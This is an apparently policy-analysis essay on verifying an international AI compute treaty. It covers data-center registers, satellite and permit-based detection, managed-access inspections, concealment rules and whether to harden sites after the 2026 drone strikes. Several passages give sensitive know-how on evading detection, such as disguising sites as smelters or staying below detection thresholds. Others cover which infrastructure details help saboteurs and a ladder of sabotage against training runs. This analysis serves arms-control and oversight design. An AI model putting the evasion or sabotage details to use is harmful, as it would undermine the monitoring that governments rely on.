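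Another difference is that Ofcom's register would record operators and their contact details, as the British government's factsheet explains, while the treaty's would record chips. Ofcom's list would still be useful for knowing whom to call. Scher and colleagues point out that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips, so a few dozen calls might account for most of Britain's AI compute even if thousands of small clusters were missing from it.

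### What the public can already see

Epoch AI's public database at first covered 13 large American sites, which had about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database had 86 sites and covered 44 percent. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated the coverage at 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Other groups are doing similar work. The Federation of American Scientists, which has campaigned on nuclear secrecy, published *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

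The searches do not require secret technology. Epoch AI learned from a news report that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Researchers checked satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings on it matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio, the group came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

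An AI data center differs from a warehouse or factory in its combination of outdoor cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Sharper pictures also let researchers estimate a site's power. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity, expressed as a flow of water.

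Public records reveal much of the rest. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI had six separate sources on the power capacity of one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, with estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

The method has weaknesses that a government could exploit. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, but one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

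Epoch AI's database also covers countries unevenly. Most of its sites are American, partly because American local governments put so many permits online. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, which makes them harder to identify in satellite images. If a mutual declaration leaked, the public would therefore learn more about China than about the United States. Governments have better satellites than Epoch AI, so the gap between what the American and Chinese governments know about each other is probably smaller.

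### What a state could still hide

How easily a state can hide a data center depends mainly on the size of the data center. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding chips at sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. They consider monitoring electricity consumption helpful only at 10,000 and above. For smaller clusters, foreign governments would have to rely on sales records, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers.

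Ten thousand H100s draw about 12 megawatts. The newer chips at Colossus 2 would need only about 8.5 megawatts for the same computing capacity, so a given amount of AI compute is becoming easier to hide. Epoch AI warns that its public research may miss sites below 100 megawatts, but if Scher and colleagues are right, an intelligence agency could find sites about a tenth of that size.

A state could also disguise a large data center as an aluminum smelter or desalination plant, which use comparable amounts of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure that none had become a data center. A government could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center had buried lines in 2025.

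By these estimates, secrecy about location is more useful for small sites than for large ones. A foreign intelligence agency has very probably found a 500-megawatt site already, so the host gives up little by declaring its address. But an agency could easily have missed a 2-megawatt site, which is still above Britain's general threshold, and the host might care a great deal about keeping it hidden if a defense contractor ran it. Hidden sites are also the ones a treaty partner most needs to hear about, so the declarations that would most increase its confidence also require the host to give up the most.

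Even at a data center whose location is public, a register of chip serial numbers could expose smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, despite American export controls. American officials could use the serial numbers to trace those chips to the companies that first bought them, and perhaps shut down the smuggling routes. China would therefore have good reason to refuse to list serial numbers even if it agreed to list buildings. An amnesty for chips bought before the treaty might weaken that objection, but the United States would have to forgive breaches of its own law.

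### An address costs less than a floor plan

A data center's owner should assume that a capable attacker knows where it is, because the owner cannot move the building and usually cannot hide it. The layout is easier to hide. An attacker who knows that both power cables run through the same trench, or which room holds the network connections, can do far more damage with far less effort.

Disclosure also does more harm when the disclosed fact is hard to change. If a guard schedule leaks, the operator can write a new one within days. But building a second power feed on a different route may take years, and rearranging a finished data hall is expensive. A leaked floor plan could therefore remain useful to an attacker for the life of the building.

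The START I site diagrams mostly showed the outside of a facility, including its boundary, its road and rail entrances, and a reference point with coordinates, so that inspectors knew which area they could enter. Inspectors could count missiles without knowing the guard schedule. For a missile base, the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* also required the diagram to show the main roads connecting the silos with the maintenance facility.

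The draft AI register would also leave out guards, power feeds and floor plans. The closest it would come to describing the inside of the building is listing the links between chips, which reveal something about how the owner has arranged the machines. The declaration would thus disclose relatively little of what a saboteur most wants, but inspectors walking through the halls would learn much more.

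American officials made similar distinctions after the 2009 leak. The Energy Department considered the passage about the Y-12 plant sensitive because it identified a specific vault, but did not consider it classified because the diagram did not show the whole complex. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said its diagrams were not classified because they gave no types or quantities of nuclear material. The equivalent precaution for a data center would be to avoid putting its location, layout and most valuable contents, such as a company's unreleased AI models, in the same document.

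Some facts about the inside of a data center are already public. American air quality permits can give the number and capacity of a site's backup generators, and the local government may have put the permit online. Epoch AI notes that the generators can sometimes carry far less than the full load, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. Anyone who reads such a permit can work out how much of the site would stop if it lost its main power supply, which is more useful to a saboteur than the address. A government would protect its data centers from attack better by reviewing these permits than by refusing to give a treaty partner a list of addresses.

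### When the partner is the likely attacker

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 without using a treaty declaration to locate them. A large data center stays in one place, so a state with drones or missiles can find it without getting the coordinates from its owner.

A declaration would also reveal any sites that an attacker's intelligence services had missed. It would show which of several similar buildings held the most chips, so that a small attack could destroy as much computing as possible. The attacker could also use a complete list to judge whether it could disable all of a rival's AI compute at once, which is hard to judge from satellite pictures because there may be sites it hasn't found.

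The United States and the Soviet Union could accept that risk partly because neither could destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in one strike. Each knew where the other's silos were but not where its submarines were at sea. START I also allowed a party to disperse its forces in a crisis and suspend notifications and inspections while it did so, according to the U.S. State Department's list of notifications. A state has no comparable way to hide its data centers. Their chips depend on heavy power and cooling equipment, and the draft AI agreement would require 14 days' notice before a state moved the chips, except in an emergency.

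The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a nuclear power that lost its data centers could still retaliate, while a country that lost its silos and submarines could not. The possibility of retaliation would deter many attacks even if the attacker had a list. It would do less to deter spying or a cyberattack whose source was hard to prove, so a declaration to a rival is more likely to worsen those threats.

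One possible remedy, modeled on the agreement between India and Pakistan, is to exchange the list together with a promise not to attack the sites on it. An unconditional promise would conflict with the draft AI agreement, which allows parties to attack AI facilities as a last resort. The parties could avoid this conflict by promising not to attack the declared sites of any state that was keeping the agreement, but they would then need a trusted way to decide who had broken it.

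Arms control researchers have also proposed handing over a list in sealed form. The state writes an entry for each site, adds a long random number, and runs both through a mathematical function that produces a short code. It gives the partner only the codes. The partner cannot work out the address from a code, and the state cannot alter an entry later without changing its code. If the partner notices a suspicious building, it asks for the matching entry. The state reveals the entry and its random number, and the partner recalculates the code to check that the site was on the original list. Sites the partner never asks about remain secret.

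This approach would work for a treaty that relied on occasional inspections, but not for the draft agreement's continuous monitoring, because the monitors need every address from the beginning. The approach also would not help the partner find a hidden site, although it would make the site much harder for the state to explain once found.

Negotiators could instead limit the first declarations to sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, most of which the other side has probably located already. Each government could then check the honesty of the other's list against its own satellite images, with little risk to either. Lowering the threshold later would make it harder to hide a forbidden project, but each step would give the partner more new addresses.

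## Can foreign inspectors and satellites check a data center without weakening its security?

A government that receives a list of another country's data centers will want to check it. Inspections create some risk for the host, which arms control treaties have reduced by letting the host cover whatever the inspectors don't need to see. Such rules would work fairly well for counting the chips in a commercial data center. They would help less with finding out what the chips compute, and least at intelligence agency sites.

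### The security case against access

An inspector may also be an intelligence officer. When the US Senate reviewed START, its Intelligence Committee covered counterintelligence and the treaty's verification rules in a classified report of more than 160 pages. A trained visitor to a data center could note the guards' routine, the route of the power cables, and how the owner cools and connects its chips. Such details would be useful to saboteurs or competitors.

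Monitoring equipment stays on site after inspectors leave. WilmerHale warns that foreign adversaries may attack a data center through its cooling, its building-management software or a vendor's connection. The firm cites an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised temperatures and forced the shops to throw away stock. A treaty sensor on a data center's cooling system would add another such connection. A hacker who took over the sensor would learn from its readings how heavily the data center was being used and, if the sensor could also send commands, might be able to interrupt service.

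Some proposed devices could also do damage by accident. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would work alongside each AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This would protect the treaty well, but an operator legally required to keep running would worry about false alarms destroying its chips.

The most valuable things in a data center are files, including customers' data and the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a training run produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security rules for AI developers, would keep weights in isolated networks, each inside a single facility, that run only authorized software and send out only a limited amount of data. A treaty device that copied the traffic between chips and sent it abroad would break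 that isolation.

But the same isolation could help a treaty partner. The standard forbids direct network links between isolated networks at different sites, which makes it harder for several sites to train one model together. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep weights inside a data center and then monitoring it closely. If inspectors could confirm that the limit on outgoing data was enforced, they would learn something useful without reading any of the data.

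### How managed access works

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for surprise inspections, which it calls challenge inspections. A member state can request one at any facility, declared or undeclared, in another member state, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the six main steps of the procedure.

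1. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The team may not include nationals of the host or of the state that made the request.
2. The requesting state draws a perimeter at least 10 meters outside any building. The host can propose a different one, but it must contain the whole of the original area. Meanwhile the host records the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter.
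3. The host lets the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides negotiate how much they will see.
4. The host shields what is sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, put covers (shrouds) over equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
5. The host can offer random selection, in which the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms inside a sensitive building.
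6. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. It might lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway.

The host may protect its national security throughout the inspection, but may not use that right to hide a violation. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that are effective, and may not keep irrelevant material.

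The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives states less time to prepare. Its model text, in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), normally requires inspectors to give 24 hours' notice, but this can be as little as two hours for another place on a site they are already visiting. The agency must give its reasons in writing. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance and have its own officials accompany the rest.

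Article 7 of the protocol lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. However, the arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For some locations, a state that cannot provide access must try without delay to satisfy the agency by other means.

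The mention of physical protection is useful for data centers because an operator with a duty to guard its site could cite that duty to set conditions on an inspection, such as keeping visitors out of the security control room. The operator would still have to allow the inspection.

The chemical rules are much less tested than their detail suggests. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) called a request "uncharted territory" more than two decades after the convention took effect. The timetable would also suit AI badly, because a large data center could complete a banned training run well within 108 hours, while chemicals can leave traces in a building for a long time. A challenge inspection would be better at finding undeclared chips, which are heavy and need a lot of power, than at detecting a particular computation.

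### What the American exclusion cost

The United States accepted the Additional Protocol with an extra clause, the National Security Exclusion. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains that this clause lets the United States refuse to apply the protocol wherever doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies.

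The government leaves excluded sites out of its declaration. If the agency asks to visit one, the government will deny access. The government also planned to stop inspectors from taking environmental samples at current and former nuclear weapon production sites. Where it admits inspectors, it may use managed access to protect national security, a right the protocol does not give countries without nuclear weapons.

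The exclusion removed most of the assurance that inspections could give about the United States as a whole. According to the analysis, the country will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at places in its civil program, and the IAEA "knows and accepts" this. Inspectors can check whether a declared civil activity matches its description, but they cannot conclude that the list of declared activities is complete.

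This did little harm to the protocol, because everyone knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and the protocol did not limit them. The United States joined mainly to encourage other states to do the same, and to show them that inspections would not put their companies at a commercial disadvantage. By the end of March 2002, 61 states had signed protocols of their own.

An AI treaty would have a different purpose, since it would most need to limit AI projects in the United States and China. If it copied the American clause, either country could lawfully leave its most worrying project off the list. The clause would also make a refusal harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume a party that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. They could do neither if the treaty gave that party a right to refuse.

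### What outsiders can learn without going in

Satellites can show that a large data center exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that a 10-megawatt site stands out because it can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs the kind of cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. They also cite a test in which software for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

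Electricity records can show a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Data centers typically have such a load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. An investigator would therefore need other evidence that a site was using its power for AI.

Even at a known AI data center, power use is a poor indicator of what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to identify types of work from power readings if the host was a capable state trying to mislead them. Temporary access to the code could make identification feasible, but the code is one of the things the host most wants to protect.

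Power is more useful as an upper limit. A site with a 10-megawatt supply cannot run 50,000 H100-equivalents unless its chips are much more efficient than those at Colossus 2. Network connections set a similar limit. If the cables leaving a building carry little data, its chips can hardly take part in a training run spread over several sites, although they could still train a model by themselves.

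Scher and colleagues compare this approach with a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors stationed outside former missile factories could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside. Scher and colleagues expect similar monitoring around a data center to give some clues about its work, but they think reasonable assurance would require some combination of cameras, inspectors and monitoring features in the chips.

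| Question | What outsiders can learn | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data center here? | Usually the answer, above about 10 megawatts | A short visit, if the building's purpose is in doubt |
| How many chips could it run? | An upper limit, from power and heat | A count of the chips inside |
| Does the hardware match the declaration? | Only whether the power supply is far too large | Checks on racks chosen at random |
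| Is it training a model or running a finished one? | Weak clues from power and network traffic | Monitoring near the chips |
| Does the work follow the rules? | Very little | Records of the work, with some of it run again as a check |

Inspectors may be able to measure power use and network traffic without entering the data hall, but they need cooperation from the operator or its suppliers. Satellites are the only outside method that works without the host's help.

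### Managed access in a data hall

Suppose a commercial data center has declared 1,000 racks, and inspectors want to check the type and number of chips. Before they arrive, staff cover labels that show customers' names and turn off the displays, though the computers can keep running. Officials lead the inspectors along a route that avoids the security control room and the rooms where outside cables enter. The inspectors choose racks at random, and the operator's technician opens each one and reads out the serial numbers. IAEA safeguards already include a similar rule that inspectors may not operate a facility themselves and must ask the operator to act.

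The number of racks they need to open depends on how small a discrepancy the treaty is meant to catch. If *k* of the 1,000 racks do not match the declaration and the inspectors open *n*, their chance of missing all of them is roughly:

(1 − *n*/1,000)^*k*

If 50 entries in a site's list of 1,000 racks are false, inspectors need to open about 60 randomly chosen racks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. With ten false entries they need to open about 260, and with only one they need to open 950. Even one undeclared rack would far exceed the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Random selection would protect much of a site's privacy under a treaty concerned with thousands of chips, but inspectors enforcing the draft's threshold would have to open almost every rack.

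*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To learn what the chips compute between visits, a treaty body would need equipment on site or a trustworthy way to check the operator's records. It could rerun some of the recorded work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak anything, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

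Nuclear inspectors already leave equipment behind. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors around the world, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. This is a better precedent for cameras and power meters than for network taps, because a camera that shows whether anyone has moved a container of uranium reveals much less than a device that reads the traffic between AI chips.

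A host could accept monitoring equipment more safely if the devices could only take readings, not control the chips, power or cooling. They should also run on a separate network, so that a hacker who got into one could not reach the rest of the site. The host could take apart a random sample of the delivered devices and install the others only if it found nothing suspicious. It could also keep the readings on site and release only agreed results, provided the treaty partner could detect any alteration.

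These precautions conflict with the MIRI draft's mechanisms for disabling chips remotely. They have to accept commands from outside, so a hacker or a hostile government might find a way to use the mechanisms too. The case for monitoring a data center that provides essential services is much stronger than the case for giving it a remote off switch.

### Sites that belong to intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency could object to almost everything in that visit. The type of hardware might reveal the agency's methods, and a record of when the machines were busy might show when it was working on something urgent. British law is likely to leave such sites out of Ofcom's register, and the MIRI draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But a government could easily hide an AI project in a building that inspectors seldom enter.

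Even a small site could exceed the draft's limit on training within days. Two megawatts can run about 2,350 H100-equivalents of recent chips, which would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in five days on the draft's assumptions about speed. The looser rule considered earlier would ban the amount of work that 5,000 H100s can do in three months. The same site would need more than six months to do that much, which would give intelligence agencies and whistleblowers more time to notice.

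A treaty with the looser rule could therefore limit the combined computing capacity of a state's lightly inspected sites. The limit would have to cover the whole country, because several small sites could share a job. With a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a violation would take about 15 months. An agency that needed more capacity for ordinary work could move the less secret part of that work to a site with normal inspections.

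Someone would still need to go inside larger agency sites. The US National Security Agency's data center in Utah reportedly needs about 65 megawatts. Even after subtracting power for cooling, a site of that size could run at least 50,000 H100-equivalents if it held only recent AI chips, and could then break the looser rule in about nine days. The Utah site may well hold mostly storage and ordinary servers, but inspectors could not confirm that from its power supply.

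One compromise, based on the chemical rules, would be to let a single inspector from a third country look at a few randomly chosen rooms from the doorway, with screens off and labels covered, and report only whether the hardware was of a type that the treaty limits. The agency would reveal a little about its equipment but nothing directly about its work. This check would be too coarse for the draft's threshold, since an inspector in a doorway could easily miss two or three servers.

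The main advantage of this compromise over the American exclusion is that a state would still have to declare the site. If negotiators cannot get intelligence agencies to accept even a declaration, they should set the treaty's limits on the assumption that each major power has some AI computing that nobody else will check.

### When does a roof become deliberate concealment?

Satellites can check a site without anyone entering it, but only if the host leaves something visible. The arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by the other side's own technical means. They did not require either country to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The two countries could therefore disagree about a measure's purpose, its effect on verification, or whether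 it was already normal practice.

The New START treaty of 2010 dropped the word "deliberate". As the NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026) shows, it banned any concealment measure that impeded verification, except for "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases" and shelters that protected weapons from the environment. (ICBMs are long-range land-based missiles.) This removed the need to prove intent, which is hard to do, but negotiators had to identify legitimate exceptions in advance.

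Because the MIRI draft keeps the word "deliberate", a government could defend almost any measure by giving an innocent reason for it. The draft also has no exception for established practice, so an operator whose buildings have always hidden their equipment would have no clear protection.

The 1972 rules led to complaints from both sides. In 1974 American officials saw a large increase in Soviet concealment around strategic weapons. It had not prevented them from checking the agreements, but they objected because it might if it kept growing. By early 1975 they had concluded that it was no longer growing. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction work. The United States replied that the shelters were there to protect against the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The American concession shows that a measure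 can have an honest purpose and still interfere with verification more than it needs to.

An operator might put up a tall screen around a substation so that nobody outside the fence could see or shoot at the electrical equipment. A satellite would still see the equipment from above, so the screen would not impede verification and should be lawful under either version of the rule.

After the drone attacks on data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, an operator has a believable security reason to cover its outdoor chillers, and it might also do so because of noise or weather. But the roof would hide the fans that analysts count, so it could impede verification whatever the owner intended. Under the 1972 wording, the roof's legality would depend largely on purpose and past practice. A company that had built such roofs for years would have a good defense, but a roof that appeared at one site soon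 after a treaty partner asked about its capacity would look suspicious. Under the New START wording, the roof would need an exception.

The host could make the roof acceptable by giving notice before building it, declaring the capacity of the equipment underneath, and letting inspectors see it. The site would stay protected against drones, and the partner would still get the information it used to get from photographs.

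Governments sometimes limit the satellite images that companies may sell. A 1996 US law, for example, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. A similar rule for data centers would hinder Epoch AI and other public researchers, but China and the United States could still use their own satellites. The rule would therefore probably not violate the traditional ban on concealment.

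A smaller country that buys its satellite images would be worse off. It could argue that purchased images are among the technical means "at its disposal", a phrase in both New START and the MIRI draft, but neither text is clear on this point. Negotiators could settle it by requiring any state that restricts commercial images of its data centers to keep supplying them to treaty partners in confidence, so that the partners can still check the sites.

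The parties would also need a forum for disputes. The 1972 agreements provided for a joint commission that met in private and published nothing without both sides' consent. This let officials discuss suspicious construction without revealing much about their intelligence sources. But the process could be slow. The United States asked about some new Soviet silos in 1973 and accepted only in early 1977 that they were for launch control. At their recent rate of growth, the largest AI data centers would double in capacity about six times in that period. An AI treaty would need to settle such questions within weeks, and it could require the host to stop work on a disputed roof in the meantime.

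## Would protecting data centers against attack break a promise not to harden them?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Companies and governments have since looked for ways to fortify such sites. But under one well-known proposal for keeping the peace, AI powers would agree not to fortify their largest AI data centers, so that each could still disable the others' most dangerous projects.

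Most of the protections that critical infrastructure rules require, such as backup generators, fences and fire protection, would do little to stop a major power with missiles, so a carefully worded promise could allow them. Burying a data center or installing missile defenses at the site would break almost any version of the promise. Cyber defense is the hardest case, because many governments require it by law, while the proposal depends on rivals being able to hack each other's data centers.

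### What the strikes destroyed

The attacks forced the sites offline and interrupted banking and payment services, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire in one should not affect the others. This works well when failures are independent. If each of three zones had a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, the chance of losing at least two together would be about three in a million. But an attacker can hit several zones on the same morning, so their failures are no longer independent. The drones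 put two of the three Emirati zones out of action.

The attacks continued, and in July Iranian state-linked media announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. By then its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas (*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Keeping a copy of the data in another country had protected customers better than keeping one in a second building in the same country.

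### The case for stronger defenses

Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, described commercial data centers as "large, relatively fragile" and without air defenses of their own (Small Wars Journal, 2026). By March, Iran's target list included 29 technology facilities in four countries, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited in the same article. A month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets.

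Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, argue that the danger will grow as companies build larger sites. They list planned American campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts, several times the size of Colossus 2. If much of an economy came to depend on a few dozen such sites, military planners would have to think about defending them from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. Before the war, FPRI (2025), an analysis from an American foreign policy institute, argued that data centers should count as national defense assets.

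The case is strongest in the Gulf, where the threat is real. Marks points out in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that a data center is no more vulnerable to a ballistic missile than an oil refinery or a desalination plant, and that Gulf states have long defended both as critical national infrastructure. Their air defenses intercepted Iranian missiles during the war. Critical status could therefore put a data center on the list of places the air force protects. The Gulf monarchies did not yet classify data centers as strategic facilities, according to Statement's *Middle East*, and Amazon had asked the Emirati and Bahraini governments for stronger protection.

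The UAE has since begun to revise its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, which Iran had threatened to destroy. Reuters based its report of the change on six people familiar with the project (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes the new design as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. The country is also considering putting the project underground, according to Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

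American operators face a much smaller risk from the air, and they have fewer legal options. John Bekisz, a security consultant quoted in Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026), notes that the law forbids them to install surface-to-air missiles and thinks that other threats matter more. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* adds that no legal framework yet lets a private operator bring down a drone in American airspace. Companies can build walls, but only the government can shoot down a missile or drone, so a treaty limit on active defenses would mostly restrict the government's own forces. That makes it simpler to put into domestic law than a limit on what thousands of owners may build.

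### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang argue for keeping data centers vulnerable. They expect that no major power would let a rival build an AI far more capable than its own, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start.

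They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view it already exists, and no treaty is needed to create it. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and enter its devices and facilities.
2. Saboteurs secretly degrade a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
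3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Military forces strike the data center or its power supply.
5. The conflict widens to many data centers, or to threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. They recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, as governments did with missile silos, so that the step would kill fewer people if it were ever taken. Developers are already moving partly in that direction. Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of planned American facilities are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

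A state could try to escape this pressure by burying its data center. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, adding several years, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site and adding chips later would be difficult. The site would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues give no worked example for the construction estimate, so it is best read as a rough judgment.

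If burying a data center delayed it by four years, the record for computing capacity at a single site would, at the current pace, double almost seven times in the meantime, an increase of more than a hundredfold. This overstates the handicap, because the owner could install the newest chips at the end, but would have to guess years in advance how much power and cooling they would need.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce fortification, unattractive as it is, because rumors of it alone could make a rival fear that its chance to intervene was disappearing. They call for "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications", modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's long-range missiles. A country with good defenses might have hoped to strike first and survive the retaliation,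 so each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. The two countries also signed an interim agreement on offensive weapons that day, as part of SALT I. It let both sides harden their missile silos, because weapons that could survive a first strike made striking first less tempting.

### How good is the analogy?

Under MAIM, a state would have to act first, on its own judgment of what a rival's researchers were doing, whereas in nuclear deterrence each side threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress toward superintelligence than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered critics the same year by defending deterrence as the best option available. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself partly answers Arnold's objection by arguing that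 the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they would not depend on spying alone.

That reply makes MAIM more dependent on treaty-style transparency than it first appears. It also leaves open what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want to distinguish "destabilizing" projects from ordinary services, but they give no numerical threshold. In April 2025, David Abecassis, who later co-authored the MIRI draft agreement, published a paper on what MAIM would need to change to work as deterrence. The draft agreement sets a numerical threshold by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments could dispute that number, but they would know when someone had exceeded it.

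The war in the Gulf offers some evidence on both sides. It confirmed that cheap weapons can disable an expensive data center for a long time. Six months after the first strikes, AWS had no date for restoring service, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But an AI developer that kept copies of a half-trained model elsewhere could resume training, much as Amazon's customers resumed their work, once it found enough spare chips. For the largest projects, finding them could take months.

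But the UAE responded to its vulnerability by planning the smaller, hardened sites that MAIM's supporters want states to renounce. Iran wanted to punish American companies and their Gulf customers, and had no evident interest in stopping a superintelligence project. The best argument against a sweeping promise is that a data center left unfortified for a treaty partner's sake is just as exposed to everyone else. The United States could accept vulnerability to China if China did the same, but it would get nothing in return for being vulnerable to Iran or a terrorist group.

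### What the draft treaty relies on

The MIRI draft also depends on states being able to disable each other's data centers, but none of its 15 articles bans hardening. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" on credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. These actions can include hacking, seizing chips and bombing. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in urgent cases the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The party must also publish its reasons, the targets, and the conditions under which it would stop.

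A single illegal training run could be enough to allow an attack, because Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker needs no advance permission. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions, but a government whose data center had been attacked might dispute that the attack was measured.

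The draft gives states one reason to strengthen their sites. Its appendix on finding chips requires monitored facilities to have physical security against unauthorized access and chip theft, so a fence around a data center is part of compliance. An owner whose building cannot meet the standard must move the chips elsewhere. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Scher and colleagues do not ask for sites far from cities. They expect that a data center could usually be shut down without much harm to people nearby, and note that many are already near cities.

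The draft would not stop a party from declaring a data center, admitting inspectors, and then covering it with concrete. The concealment rule would not apply if the concrete hid nothing from verification. The lack of a ban on hardening could weaken Article XII, because Scher and colleagues want consolidated chips to be easy to disable.

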